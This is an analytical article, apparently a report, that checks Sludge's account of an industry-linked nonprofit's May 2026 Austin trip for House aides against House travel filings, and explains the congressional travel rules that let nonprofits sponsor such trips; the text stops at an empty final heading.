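# The Industry-Funded Austin Trip for Congressional Aides Working on a Federal AI Bill

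## What Sludge reported and what its argument assumes

In late May 2026, aides from the US House of Representatives spent three days in and around Austin, Texas, visiting technology companies and university laboratories. The ITI Institute, a nonprofit affiliated with a trade association that lobbies for technology companies, organised and paid for the visit, according to its *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026). The form is part of the travel filing that House rules require after a privately paid trip. On 4 June, two House members released a draft federal law on artificial intelligence (AI) that would override some state AI laws. Six days later, Sludge, a small news site that covers money in politics, published an article connecting the trip with the draft.

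### Aides, trade associations and draft bills

Members of Congress leave much of the daily work of lawmaking to aides, who may work for a single member, a committee or a party leader. TechCongress, which places technology fellows in congressional offices, says its fellows write letters and memos, do research, and staff hearings and meetings. In a member's own office, the chief of staff runs the office and the legislative director oversees work on bills. Aides can't vote, but they have a large say in what a member reads about a bill before voting on it.

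A committee counsel is a lawyer employed by a congressional committee to advise on the bills it handles, and often to write them. A senior counsel for the House Energy and Commerce Committee went on the Austin trip. On a form dated a month earlier, the counsel described handling communications and technology issues, and expected that hearing from companies about the uses of AI would "inform my work on the Committee's legislative and oversight efforts."

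The trade association behind the sponsor is the Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (Sludge abbreviates it ITIC). *Information Technology Industry Council*, a profile on the website of NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, describes ITI as an advocacy organisation and "the global voice of the tech sector". ITI represents 80 companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race*, and its president and chief executive is Jason Oxman. The ITI Institute is a 501(c)(3), a type of nonprofit that US tax law reserves for charitable, educational and similar purposes and allows to lobby only within limits. In its agenda for Austin, the institute described its mission as showing and teaching the "tangible, everyday benefits" that technology and AI bring to American communities.

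The bill in the story is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. Its lead authors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They and four colleagues, two from each party, released it as a discussion draft, which is text shared for comment before any member formally introduces it as a bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that such drafts are meant to start a conversation and draw feedback. Obernolte said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that he wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" and strengthen the text before introducing it. The wording was therefore still open to change when the aides came home from Austin, and also after the draft came out. In mid-October, Sludge journalists Moore and Shaw wrote in *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*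 (2026) that Congress had so far failed to regulate AI.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Alternatively, Congress can set a federal minimum and leave states free to demand more. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft "would override some state laws." The override would apply to state laws on the development of AI models and would lapse after three years.

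People who favour preemption usually argue that AI rules should be uniform. Two weeks before the trip, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported remarks by Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about a "patchwork" that could disrupt innovation. Opponents answer that states have acted where Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the present floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling." Obernolte and Trahan made their own case on the day of the release in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

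### The article of 10 June

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) centres on the claim that "a tech industry nonprofit" flew a dozen important congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The full headline describes the tech giants as "Pushing to Block State Rules." The summary under it names Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, and says the aides met both executives and lobbyists.

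Shaw picked out the travellers whose jobs bear most directly on AI law. He listed senior counsels on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, and an aide to Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, who counts and gathers Republican votes. He also named the legislative directors of Valerie Foushee and Ted Lieu, who help to chair the House Democrats' task force on AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), published the same day as the Sludge article, reported that the task force was studying in June which AI policies Democrats should take up if they won the House in the midterm elections. Democrats were then split between working out a compromise with Republicans and pressing for sweeping rules of their own.

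After listing the aides on the trip, Shaw turned to the draft bill, which he said was released four days after they returned. According to the travel filing, they returned on 28 May, seven days before the release, and Foushee's legislative director did not go. Shaw wrote that the 269-page draft would require large AI developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and would bar states from enacting new AI regulations for three years. He presented it as part of "a years-long industry campaign" for a federal standard. By his count, 38 states enacted more than 100 AI bills in 2025 alone, on subjects from algorithmic discrimination to deepfakes, and he wrote that ITI and its members had made eliminating such laws a legislative priority.

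The publicly available part of the article ends with two reactions to the draft, neither of which concerns the trip. Oxman praised the draft on ITI's behalf and looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation." J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the watchdog group Public Citizen, said that it "strips states of their authority" to respond to harms that consumers already suffer.

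Most of the article is behind a paywall, which begins after those five paragraphs. Sludge last modified the page on 19 October 2026. The visible change is an added subject tag for the ITI Institute, and the free part contains no correction. ITI, the ITI Institute and the House offices do not appear to have responded to the article publicly, though Shaw may quote a response in the paywalled part.

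The closest thing to a response from the sponsor is a statement written before the article, which accompanied the ITI Institute's list of invitees. In it, the institute called the visit an "educational trip" for aides from both parties, chosen because they work on technology policy, including AI, export controls, semiconductors and energy.

### The outlet and its series

An older version of Sludge's About page describes it as a nonprofit outlet for investigative journalism on lobbying and money in politics. It accepts no money from advertisers, interest groups or corporations, and it is a project of the Participatory Politics Foundation, a 501(c)(3). The directory Find Your News lists it as a two-person newsroom that is funded mainly by small donations from readers and reaches a wider audience through republishing agreements. The two are David Moore, who runs the foundation, and Donald Shaw,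 who wrote the Austin article. Shaw used to report for MapLight, where he traced correlations between campaign contributions and votes.

Sludge says it aims to expose the "conflicts of interest that drive systemic corruption," so readers can expect that aim to guide which facts it reports. But most of its factual claims concern things that House offices and sponsors must disclose, and anyone can look those up.

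The Austin article was one of a series. In September 2025, Sludge's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* covered trips that House and Senate aides took during the August recess, including company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) covered another sponsor, the Innovative Future Collective, which had taken aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Moore counted 12 current or recent corporate lobbyists among the 15 people on its advisory committee. A follow-up that July, *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* (Shaw, 2026), reported that the collective calls the trips educational and had told Sludge in March that it "does not engage in advocacy." Google and Amazon, whose executives regularly take part in the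 collective's programmes, have both disclosed that they fund it.

In October, Shaw's *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (2026) described a third sponsor, GlobalWIN, a nonprofit whose corporate partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta. GlobalWIN had taken aides to visit companies in the San Francisco Bay Area the month before. The group included the deputy chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. At Anthropic, the aides discussed AI policy with the company's president.

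The reports involve different sponsors, closest to different political parties, but in each one an industry-backed nonprofit pays for the trip, companies host the aides, and the aides work on matters in which those companies have a stake. Sludge leaves readers to draw the conclusion from this pattern.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument that the Austin headline implies has five premises:

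1. The technology industry paid for the trip.
2. The trip gave its companies a chance to press their case.
3. The aides who travelled were drafting the federal AI bill.
4. The companies want state AI rules blocked.
5. Access of this kind changes legislation.

If all five assumptions hold, the industry paid for influence over a bill that would do what the industry wanted. Shaw asserts the first four and leaves the fifth to the reader.

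The first premise depends on what counts as "industry-funded." The ITI Institute, a nonprofit, paid for the trip directly, so the phrase is accurate only if the institute is close enough to the industry, or gets enough of its money from it, for its spending to count as the industry's.

For the second, Shaw relies on the programme itself, which consisted of three days of company tours and briefings with lobbyists present. Sludge had explained the reasoning nine months earlier, in 2025, writing that such trips let lobbyists and executives "present their industry's case directly to congressional staff" and that the agendas typically lack watchdog groups to balance them. These are two complaints, one about the companies' presence and one about their critics' absence, and an agenda could be open to the first but not the second.

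Sludge states the third premise in a stronger and a weaker form. In the headline, the aides are "drafting" the bill. In the body, Shaw wrote that they came from the committees and offices "that will determine the fate of AI legislation." An aide to the majority whip can help decide whether a bill passes without writing any of it, so the weaker description could be accurate for some travellers even if the headline is not.

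On the fourth assumption, Shaw attributed the desire to eliminate state laws to "ITI and its member companies" as a group. The argument holds only if the companies that received the aides in Austin share that desire, and if "block" means roughly the same thing in their lobbying as in the draft. A company might want to eliminate every state AI law, or only those that regulate how developers build and test their models.

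The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which Shaw never states in the open paragraphs. He mentions the return from Austin and the release of the draft in one sentence, with the number of days between them, which suggests that the trip had some influence. This could mean two things. On the stronger reading, some passage in the draft, or in a later version, differs from what Congress would have written had the aides stayed in Washington. On the weaker reading, no passage need have changed, but the companies got three days of the aides' attention while their critics got nothing comparable, and that imbalance affects legislation over many bills and many trips. Evidence for one reading would not settle the other. Comparing successive texts might reveal a changed clause, but a gradual shift in what aides know and whom they call would leave very little written evidence.

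## What the House filings show about the trip

House aides must report a privately paid trip within 15 days of returning to the Clerk of the House, who keeps the chamber's records. They must attach the sponsor's statement of costs, the list of invitees, the agenda and the letter in which the House Ethics Committee approved the travel. The Clerk of the House (2026) has published such filings for at least six of the aides who went to Austin. The filings match most of Shaw's account of the trip, but not his count of the travellers, the date he gave for their return or his inclusion of one aide in the group.

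### Invitations and attendance

The ITI Institute was sending invitations by 20 April, five weeks before departure. The filing of an aide to the House select committee on China includes an email invitation that a vice president of the institute sent that Monday afternoon, asking for an answer by the end of the next day. The deadline was probably short because House aides must request approval at least 30 days before they leave, which for a flight on 26 May meant by Sunday, 26 April. Three of the request forms are dated 23 or 24 April, the Thursday and Friday of that week. The Ethics Committee sent its approvals on 21 May, five days before the flight.

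According to the email, the group would include "approximately 15 House staff." The institute invited 77 aides, based on a count of the names on its list. Twelve accepted, and ten made the trip.

| Where the aides worked | Invited | Accepted | Travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| Party leaders' offices | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Other members' offices | 43 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 12 | 10 |

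The 43 include two aides to Pete Aguilar, the House Democratic Caucus chair, because the institute listed them under his California seat rather than with the leadership.

Committee aides were the most likely to go. About one in four of those invited went to Austin, compared with one in fourteen from members' offices. This may reflect their jobs, since an aide who works mainly on technology can justify a three-day trip to tour chip factories more easily than a chief of staff can. The institute also invited aides to the Speaker and to the leaders and whips of both parties, but only Emmer's senior policy adviser went.

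It had also invited Obernolte's chief of staff and one of his senior legislative assistants, about six weeks before he and Trahan released the draft. Neither aide went, and nobody from Trahan's office was on the list.

The institute described the visit as bipartisan, and it invited aides from both parties. The invitees included 31 who worked for Republicans and 23 who worked for Democrats, not counting committee aides, whose party the list mostly doesn't give. The split was more lopsided among those who flew. Three of the four travellers who worked for an individual member or a party leader worked for Republicans, although with so few people that could easily be chance.

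Six of the ten travellers worked for committees. Three were lawyers for Energy and Commerce: the chief counsel and a senior counsel of its Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, and a third whom the institute listed under the full committee. The other committee aides were the deputy staff director of Foreign Affairs, the security director of Homeland Security's cybersecurity subcommittee, and a policy aide from the select committee on China. Emmer's adviser was the only leadership aide. The remaining three were the chiefs of staff to Republicans Vern Buchanan of Florida and Nick Langworthy of New York, and Lieu's legislative director.

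Before the trip, each aide had to explain on a form how it related to their work. In a request attached to the Clerk of the House's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form*, Lieu's legislative director cited "AI and technology policy" and hoped to advise the congressman better after seeing how companies build and deploy their systems. The aide from the China committee wrote about "winning the tech competition against China" and did not mention AI. So AI law was only one of the reasons for going, even among aides the institute chose for their technology portfolios.

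### Three days of visits

The institute called the programme "Building the American Tech Stack." A tech stack is the layers beneath a finished product, from chips and electricity through data centres to the software people use. The institute wrote an agenda for the Ethics Committee before the trip and updated it afterwards. The updated version is the better guide to what happened, but it is still a schedule. Its descriptions are in the future tense, and it lists the location of the first night's dinner as "to be determined."

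On Tuesday 26 May, the group met at Dulles airport outside Washington at 11 in the morning and landed in Austin shortly before four. On the bus to the hotel, the institute's executive director introduced the organisation and the plan for the visits. The first stop was Google's Austin office, where from 5:45 to 7 speakers from Google, its cloud business and Waymo gave a presentation on AI, energy, data centres and self-driving cars. Waymo is a self-driving car company that has the same parent company as Google.

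The institute then paid for a two-hour dinner, where three people spoke about the layers of the stack: Zoom's chief marketing officer, a policy director from the chip designer Nvidia, and ITI's general counsel, who also runs its policy work. Nvidia had no other part in the programme.

**Wednesday 27 May.** The bus left the hotel at 7:30 in the morning, and the aides walked back from dinner just after eight in the evening. They had eight stops in between:

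- Breakfast and a tour at the University of Texas's advanced computing centre, whose supercomputers serve thousands of researchers.
- An hour with Schneider Electric, which makes energy-management equipment, at the stadium of the soccer club Austin FC. The subject was the electricity grid and the demands that data centres place on it.
- Dell's headquarters in Round Rock, north of Austin, for demonstrations of business computing and a visit to the company's AI lab.
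- Lunch at the ballpark of the Round Rock Express, a minor-league baseball club. Staff from the club and from the Texas Rangers covered motion tracking, automated ball-and-strike calls and a computerised pitching machine.
- A 45-minute tour of an Amazon warehouse in Pflugerville, where AI systems coordinate robots and conveyor belts.
- Applied Materials, which builds the machines that chip factories use, for a walk around its production floor.
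- The university's robotics laboratories, for 40 minutes of demonstrations.
- Dinner at the offices of Cisco, the networking company, with a talk on securing the infrastructure that AI runs on.

For both sports venues, the institute specified that the aides would be there for a briefing and would not watch a game.

On Thursday 28 May, the aides spent the morning at AMD, another chip designer, where they toured the testing laboratories and heard from the chief technology officer. They spent lunch and the early afternoon at Samsung's Austin chip factory, where they viewed the clean room. The institute paid for the lunch. Their flight left at 5 p.m. and landed at Dulles at 9:10 p.m.

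The twelve sessions total just under 17 hours. Samsung and AMD had the longest company visits, at more than two hours each. With Applied Materials, they account for almost six hours, so about a third of the programme was about designing or making chips. Google had an hour and a quarter. The university, the only host that was neither a business nor a sports club, had less than an hour and a half across its two stops. No session had AI legislation as its stated subject, but the invitation also promised questions and answers over lunch and dinner, and the filings don't record what anyone asked.

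Buchanan's chief of staff took no part in Wednesday's activities, according to a footnote to the participant list, which the Clerk of the House (2026) also published with the Homeland Security aide's papers. The chief of staff therefore missed eight of the twelve sessions, and only nine aides visited Dell, Amazon, Applied Materials and Cisco.

The hosts stayed the same between the two versions of the agenda, but many speakers changed. The institute had named 28 speakers in advance. The updated agenda keeps 16 of them and adds 17 others, several of whom worked in government affairs. Google and Samsung replaced everyone they had originally put forward. When the Ethics Committee approved the trip, it therefore knew which organisations the aides would visit and the topics of the visits, but did not have an accurate list of the people they would meet.

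Under "meetings and events attended," the Energy and Commerce senior counsel referred readers to the agenda. The only first-hand description by a traveller in these filings is a couple of lines from Lieu's legislative director about "very full days touring aspects of the tech stack." It mentions Samsung, Google, AMD, Dell, the university and a discussion of technology in sports, which roughly matches the agenda.

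### What the trip cost

The institute reported the same expenses for the aide from the China committee and the two aides from the Energy and Commerce subcommittee. It spent less on the deputy staff director of Foreign Affairs, who did not accept a flight home.

| Expense | Each of three aides | Foreign Affairs aide | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | $1,121.95 | $607.43 | $514.52 |
| Lodging | $422.90 | $422.90 | $0.00 |
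| Meals | $229.46 | $214.28 | $15.18 |
| Total | $1,774.31 | $1,244.61 | $529.70 |

The lodging figure works out to $211.45 a night for two nights. Most of the gap in transport is presumably the price of the return flight. The $15.18 for meals also makes sense, because the updated agenda lists a dinner paid for by the institute around the time of Thursday's journey to the airport, and someone who wasn't flying back with the group could have missed it. These small differences are mildly reassuring, because the institute had to certify that it was reporting actual costs and not a flat allowance, and the Foreign Affairs aide's figures look like actual costs.

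The institute spent $6,567.54 on these four aides. The cost of the whole trip can only be estimated. If the institute spent the standard $1,774.31 on each of the other six, the total was about $17,200. That may be a little high, since Buchanan's chief of staff missed a full day of meals and might have made separate travel arrangements. If each of the six had cost as little as the Foreign Affairs aide, the total would have been about $14,000.

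A search found no filings for four of the six: the aides to Emmer, Buchanan and Langworthy, and the third Energy and Commerce lawyer. This is weak evidence that they failed to file, because some of the paperwork evidently reached the Clerk in parts. File names inside the Foreign Affairs and Homeland Security filings refer to missing pages and, in one case, a missing signature, which the aides or their offices seem to have supplied later.

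The reported sums also leave out the institute's own staff, any money it lost on the two aides who dropped out, and the time of the 33 people who spoke at the sessions. The institute stated that the hosts provided briefings and access to their sites but did not help pay for the travel. Two hours with senior staff and a tour of a working chip factory may well have cost a company such as Samsung more than an aide's plane ticket, but House forms do not include that cost.

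### Where the article differs

Shaw got the outline right. The institute paid for the three days, and the aides he identified all traveled except Foushee's legislative director. His list of companies is also correct, although Nvidia only provided a speaker. Sludge also tagged the article with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company was on the agenda, and the free part of the article does not say they were.

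The number of aides is wrong, though, and the error may have come from the "list of confirmed participants" that the institute drew up after the trip. The list has 12 names, but according to a footnote, two of those aides accepted and received approval but "did not attend." They were the legislative directors to Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, and Valerie Foushee.

A reporter who counted the names but missed the footnote would get "a dozen" and would place Foushee's legislative director in Austin, as Shaw did. The mistake is easy to make. The file is named "Post Travel Final List of Attendees," although two people on the list did not attend, and software that extracts text from the Energy and Commerce senior counsel's filing can omit the note about them.

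If Shaw worked from the filings, as the details in his article suggest, he also had only a few days to check. The institute signed its cost statements on 4 June, the day of the draft's release. Lieu's legislative director signed the travel report on 5 June, the senior counsel did so on 8 June, and the article came out on 10 June.

The mistake about Foushee's office matters more than the difference between ten aides and twelve, because Shaw's summary emphasises aides to the "co-chairs", plural, of the House Democrats' AI task force. The institute had invited Foushee's chief of staff and legislative director, but neither went. Lieu was the only task force leader with an aide on the trip, and the only Democrat to send anyone from a member's own office, so the trip reached fewer of the Democrats working on AI policy than the article suggests.

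The remaining error concerns the date. Shaw's gap of four days would put the aides' return on Sunday 31 May. In the filings, that date appears only in the Ethics Committee's letter to the Foreign Affairs deputy staff director. The committee approved travel from 26 to 31 May and noted that the aide would not use the sponsor's return transport. The aide had apparently planned to come back separately at the end of the weekend. The ITI Institute entered 28 May as the return date on its form for the same aide, and the agenda and the committee's letters to the other five aides all have the trip ending that day.

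The draft came out on a Thursday, seven days after the group landed on a Thursday evening. Shaw may have opened the Foreign Affairs filing first, or taken the latest date he could find. Or he may have counted working days, since four fell between the two Thursdays.

Whether the gap was four days or seven, the timing is weak evidence that anything the aides heard on the trip made it into the version released on 4 June. The longer gap makes the timing look slightly less suspicious, but the draft was long, and its writers had probably settled most of the text before the aides flew to Austin.

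## When a trip counts as industry-funded and what House rules allow

Sludge called the Austin visit "industry-funded" in its headline, which is accurate only if the ITI Institute's money is effectively the industry's. The test in House rules is narrower and depends on whether the organisation paying for a trip employs a registered lobbyist, meaning a person listed under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act as paid to lobby. A trip can be industry-funded in the everyday sense and still pass that test.

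### Four meanings of "industry-funded"

A trip is most clearly industry-funded when a company pays directly for an aide's travel. That would be true if Samsung had bought ten plane tickets so that aides could tour its chip factory.

A trade association can also pay for a trip. The Consumer Technology Association, which runs the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, does so openly. Its *Private Sponsor Travel Certification Form* for January 2026 lists a flight, local transport, two hotel nights, meals and a one-day conference pass offered to Senate aides, worth about $2,417 per person. The association represents technology companies, so few people would object to calling that trip industry-funded also.

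Whether a trip counts as industry-funded is harder to decide when companies finance a nonprofit that pays for the aides' travel. The best-documented example is the Congressional Institute, which runs retreats for House aides, nearly all of them Republicans. Przybyla reported in *Lobbyists Exploit Massive Loophole to Wine and Dine Lawmakers*, a 2024 investigation by Politico and the University of Maryland's Howard Center, that private interest groups pay the institute $3 million a year in dues. Member companies don't buy aides' tickets directly, but the institute could fund few trips without their dues. In fiscal 2023, dues made up 86% of its revenue, and more than half of its spending went to hosting congressional trips.

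Finally, companies might contribute only their time and access to their sites. That alone does not make a trip industry-funded, because otherwise every factory tour would count, including one that taxpayers paid for.

The Austin hosts gave time and access. In a statement attached to its request for approval, the ITI Institute said it was "solely responsible for planning, organizing, and paying for the trip." If that is true, no company or trade association paid for the trip directly, though companies may still finance the institute.

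### Who stands behind the ITI Institute

The institute also stated that no other entity was providing money, services or in-kind help "intended to finance any aspect of the trip." Because that covers only support meant for the trip, the statement would still be accurate if Google or ITI gave the institute a million dollars a year for its general work.

Several facts tie the institute to ITI. In its invitations, the institute gave its full name as the Information Technology Industry Institute, which differs from ITI's name by one word. ITI's general counsel spoke at the first dinner. The institute's address is 700 K Street NW, Suite 600, in Washington, the same suite listed for ITI in Association Insight's directory.

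The two are separate legal entities, however. ITI is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations, which can lobby without limit. The institute is a 501(c)(3), so donors can usually deduct their gifts as charitable contributions.

ITI could easily afford trips like this one. The directory lists ITI's 2021 revenue as $20.5 million, and the Austin trip cost roughly $17,000, less than a tenth of one percent of that. The directory is a weak source, though. The highest membership fee it lists is $25,000, which would bring in only $2 million from 80 members, so some of its figures are probably old or incomplete.

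A search for the institute's directors and donors found neither. The filings identify two of its staff: an executive director, who signed the cost statements as an officer, and a vice president, who sent invitations. Neither has an ITI title in the filings. It is therefore unclear whether the two organisations share officers, whether ITI appoints the institute's board, or whether ITI or any of its member companies has given the institute money.

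Most charities above a modest size must file a Form 990 tax return each year and show it to anyone who asks. The institute's form should list its directors, senior staff and related organisations. It probably won't identify donors, because public charities can remove contributors' names from the copy they release.

The institute is a charity that shares a trade association's name and office suite, and it takes aides to see companies in that association's industry. Its funds most likely come from the association or its members. Shaw's phrase in the body of the article, "a tech industry nonprofit", fits what is known. "Industry-funded" goes further and is probably right, but nobody has shown where the institute's money comes from.

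### From invitation to public filing

Under House Rule 25, clause 5, aides may not accept most gifts. They may accept travel connected with their official duties if the House Ethics Committee approves it in advance. The committee sets out the details in its travel regulations and collects the evidence on standard forms. For a trip like Austin, the procedure has five steps:

1. The sponsor completes a form. It lists everyone it has invited and why, attaches an hour-by-hour agenda, explains its interest in the subject and states whether it employs a registered lobbyist. On the final page of the House sponsor form, the person who signs must also certify that they are not a registered lobbyist themselves.
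2. The aide completes a traveller form, explaining how the trip relates to their job and whether they know of any registered lobbyist who helped to arrange it. The committee normally refuses requests that arrive less than 30 days before departure.
3. The member who employs the aide authorises the trip on the same form, and certifies that it relates to the aide's duties and won't create the appearance of using public office for private gain.
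4. The committee sends its approval in writing. Without it, the aide may not leave.
5. Within 10 days of the aide's return, the sponsor supplies a statement of what it actually spent. The aide files the full set of papers with the Clerk of the House by the 15-day deadline, and the employing member signs again, this time to confirm that the expenses were necessary.

The Energy and Commerce senior counsel met the deadlines, signing the traveller form 33 days before departure and the final report four days before it was due. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, also signed the report. The Ethics Committee has ten members, split evenly between the parties, and its Republican chair and senior Democrat both signed the approval letter of 21 May.

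This process is fairly demanding for a three-day trip, which is why so much about the Austin trip is public. But the Ethics Committee relies heavily on what sponsors and aides tell it, and the sponsor can be closely involved in the aide's paperwork. In its first invitation to the senior counsel, which the Clerk of the House published with the counsel's papers, the institute promised to help with the ethics documents. The aide from the China committee listed the institute's vice president as the email contact on the request for approval, so the Ethics Committee's questions about the trip could have gone to the organisation paying for it.

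The same correspondence shows that the institute first invited the counsel on 12 March, for a trip from 28 to 30 April. On 24 March, it wrote again and said that the House had changed its calendar the day before, so the trip would now run from 26 to 28 May. On the original dates, the aides would have returned five weeks before Obernolte and Trahan released the draft. The House's calendar change cut that gap to a week, which makes it harder to believe that anyone timed the trip to the draft.

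Enforcement has been patchy. In its *CLC Letter to House Ethics Committee re Travel Gift Enforcement* (2023), the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center complained of "substantial discrepancies" between what the forms require and what travellers filed in the first half of that year. It called the problem widespread and argued that lax enforcement of basic rules encourages people to ignore the others. Some of the Austin filings also seem to have been incomplete at first.

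### From Abramoff to the one-day limit

Lobbyists were not supposed to pay for congressional travel even before the scandal that led to the current rules. The Center for Public Integrity (2006) reviewed travel filings from January 2000 to June 2005 and found at least 90 trips, costing about $145,000 in total, for which lawmakers or aides had originally named a registered lobbying firm as a sponsor. By April 2006, travellers had amended about a fifth of those forms to name a different sponsor. Some may have been correcting honest mistakes, such as naming a lobbying firm when its client had paid. Either way, no one seems to have checked the forms closely when they were filed.

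Washington lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty in January 2006 to fraud, tax evasion and conspiracy to bribe public officials. He admitted giving lawmakers trips in exchange for help for his clients. The House rewrote its travel rules in January 2007, and later that year Congress passed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, its last major overhaul of lobbying law.

The main limits now appear in question 8 of the House sponsor form. A form that the American Enterprise Institute filed for a trip in March 2026 has the full wording. A sponsor must tick one of three boxes:

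- (a) It is a university or other institution of higher education.
- (b) It does not employ or retain a registered federal lobbyist or foreign agent.
- (c) It does employ or retain one, but the trip is for a one-day event and the lobbyist had no more than a minimal part in arranging it.

A sponsor that ticks (c) must state in question 9 of the form whether it is offering no lodging, one night or two, and must explain why a second night is warranted. The aide must also explain this in box 6(b) of the traveller form. A sponsor that ticks (b) skips these steps and can take aides away for up to the general cap, which Sludge's *How Lobbyists Wine and Dine Members of Congress Despite Gift Ban* (2024) gives as seven days.

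Question 8 covers only the sponsor's own lobbyists, not those who work for its donors, sit on its board or work for an affiliated organisation in the same building. A trade association that lobbies can therefore set up a separate nonprofit, keep the lobbyists on its own payroll and have the nonprofit pay for travel. *National Journal Focuses on Widely Used Exceptions to the Congressional Travel Rules* (2014), a post on the legal blog Inside Political Law, explained that a nonprofit without a lobbyist can generally pay for congressional travel even when its funders could not do so directly.

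Many organisations use this arrangement. The American Israel Education Foundation, an affiliate of the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, pays for members of Congress to visit Israel. According to Roll Call's *Members Flock to Israel With Travel Loophole* (2011), the two "share leaders, employees and money." Craig Holman of Public Citizen, who had helped Congress draft the 2007 rules, told the newspaper that negotiators had written in "a huge gaping loophole" for nonprofits. Przybyla reported that industry insiders tied to the American Sugar Cane League formed the Louisiana Sugar Cane Foundation after the reforms, and that it has since sponsored about a third of House aides' visits to sugar-growing regions.

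The Ethics Committee knows about these ties and approves the trips anyway. Roll Call's *Heritage Foundation Illustrates Travel Restriction Loopholes* (2012) quoted Meredith McGehee, then at the Campaign Legal Center, as saying that the committee's approval "gives a patina of respectability" to such travel. But the committee can hardly refuse a sponsor on grounds that aren't in the rules.

House members and aides have taken at least 17,000 privately paid trips since 2012, according to CNS Maryland's *Lobbyists use nonprofits to sponsor trips for House* (2024). The Congressional Institute paid for about a quarter of them, and eleven of the institute's twelve board members were current or former federal lobbyists. Of the ten biggest sponsors, nine had current or former lobbyists on their boards or in leadership. These totals include trips nobody would object to, so they're better evidence of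 how common this kind of sponsorship is than of how much harm it does.

### Why the Austin trip could last three days

The institute's answer to question 8 has to be inferred, because the Clerk's copies of its sponsor form are scanned images without searchable text. The other papers suggest it ticked box (b), no registered lobbyist. The institute is not a university, and it ran sessions on three separate days, which is hard to describe as a one-day event. If it had ticked (c), aides who stayed two nights would have had to explain the second in box 6(b) of their traveller forms. All three aides whose forms are legible, including Lieu's legislative director, stayed two nights and left that box blank.

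A blank box is weak evidence by itself, since aides do leave boxes blank. But the Ethics Committee approved the travel dates for all six aides whose letters are public, and its lawyers would presumably have asked about the second night if the institute had reported having a lobbyist. A false answer would also be risky, because anyone can search the federal lobbying register.

If ITI had been the sponsor, it would almost certainly have had to tick (c) and keep to a one-day event, because it lobbies Congress. Wednesday's programme might have qualified, with two hotel nights if the Ethics Committee accepted the explanation. The aides would then have missed Google and the introductory dinner on Tuesday, and AMD and Samsung on Thursday. Those four sessions took up seven and three-quarter hours, nearly half of the programme, and involved two of the four companies that Sludge named in its summary.

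That is roughly what ITI's industry gained by having a separate nonprofit pay, and it is a meaningful gain, though most of the hosts could have met the aides anyway. The arrangement is also legal if the institute has no lobbyist of its own. Anna Massoglia of OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, told Przybyla that this way of paying for travel "absolutely emulates money laundering." That comparison is too harsh for the Austin trip, because the institute put its name on every form and the agenda listed ITI's general counsel under his ITI title.

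### The Senate rule and the America First retreat

The Senate's travel rules treat charities differently from the House's. The Senate sponsor form that the Consumer Technology Association completed has separate options for trips whose sponsors are all 501(c)(3)s. Those sponsors can run a three-day trip within the continental United States even if they employ lobbyists. The House limits a charity with its own lobbyist to one day, the same as a company.

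| Sponsor | Trip for House aides | Trip for Senate aides within the continental US |
|---|---|---|
| Any organisation with no registered lobbyist | Several days | Three days |
| 501(c)(3) with a registered lobbyist | One-day event | Three days |
| Company or trade association with a registered lobbyist | One-day event | One-day event |

The Senate is stricter about lobbyists joining a trip. For a three-day trip, a Senate sponsor must certify that no registered lobbyist will accompany the aides "at any point throughout the trip," while a House sponsor certifies only that no lobbyist will accompany them "on any segment of the trip." The Senate form uses both phrases but reserves "any segment" for one-day events, so the Senate evidently means something broader by "at any point."

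A retreat run by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, is a useful test case. The institute's *Upcoming Programming* advertises an annual summit for Senate Republican chiefs of staff and committee staff directors, and calls it a "premier educational retreat". A registered lobbyist reportedly spoke to the aides at the 2026 retreat, but a search did not find the original report, so it is safer to treat the case as hypothetical.

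Suppose the think tank, a 501(c)(3), paid for the aides' travel and a registered lobbyist gave a talk. The retreat's length would be fine if it did not exceed three days, but the talk might be a problem. On a strict reading, a lobbyist who spends an hour in the room has accompanied the aides at one point in the trip. On a looser reading, "accompany" means travelling with the group or staying alongside it, so a speaker who arrives, talks and leaves has not accompanied them. The strict reading fits the wording better, but the Senate Ethics Committee's interpretation would decide the question. If the aides or their offices paid for the travel, the limits on sponsored travel wouldn't apply.

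Talks by lobbyists are routine on House trips. At the Congressional Institute's retreat in February 2024, 11 lobbyists addressed senior House aides, and executives from Microsoft, Google and Meta led a panel on AI. Przybyla found no House rule against lobbyists speaking at such events. So even if some of the Austin speakers were registered lobbyists, including them probably would not have broken the travel rules.

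### Changing the rules

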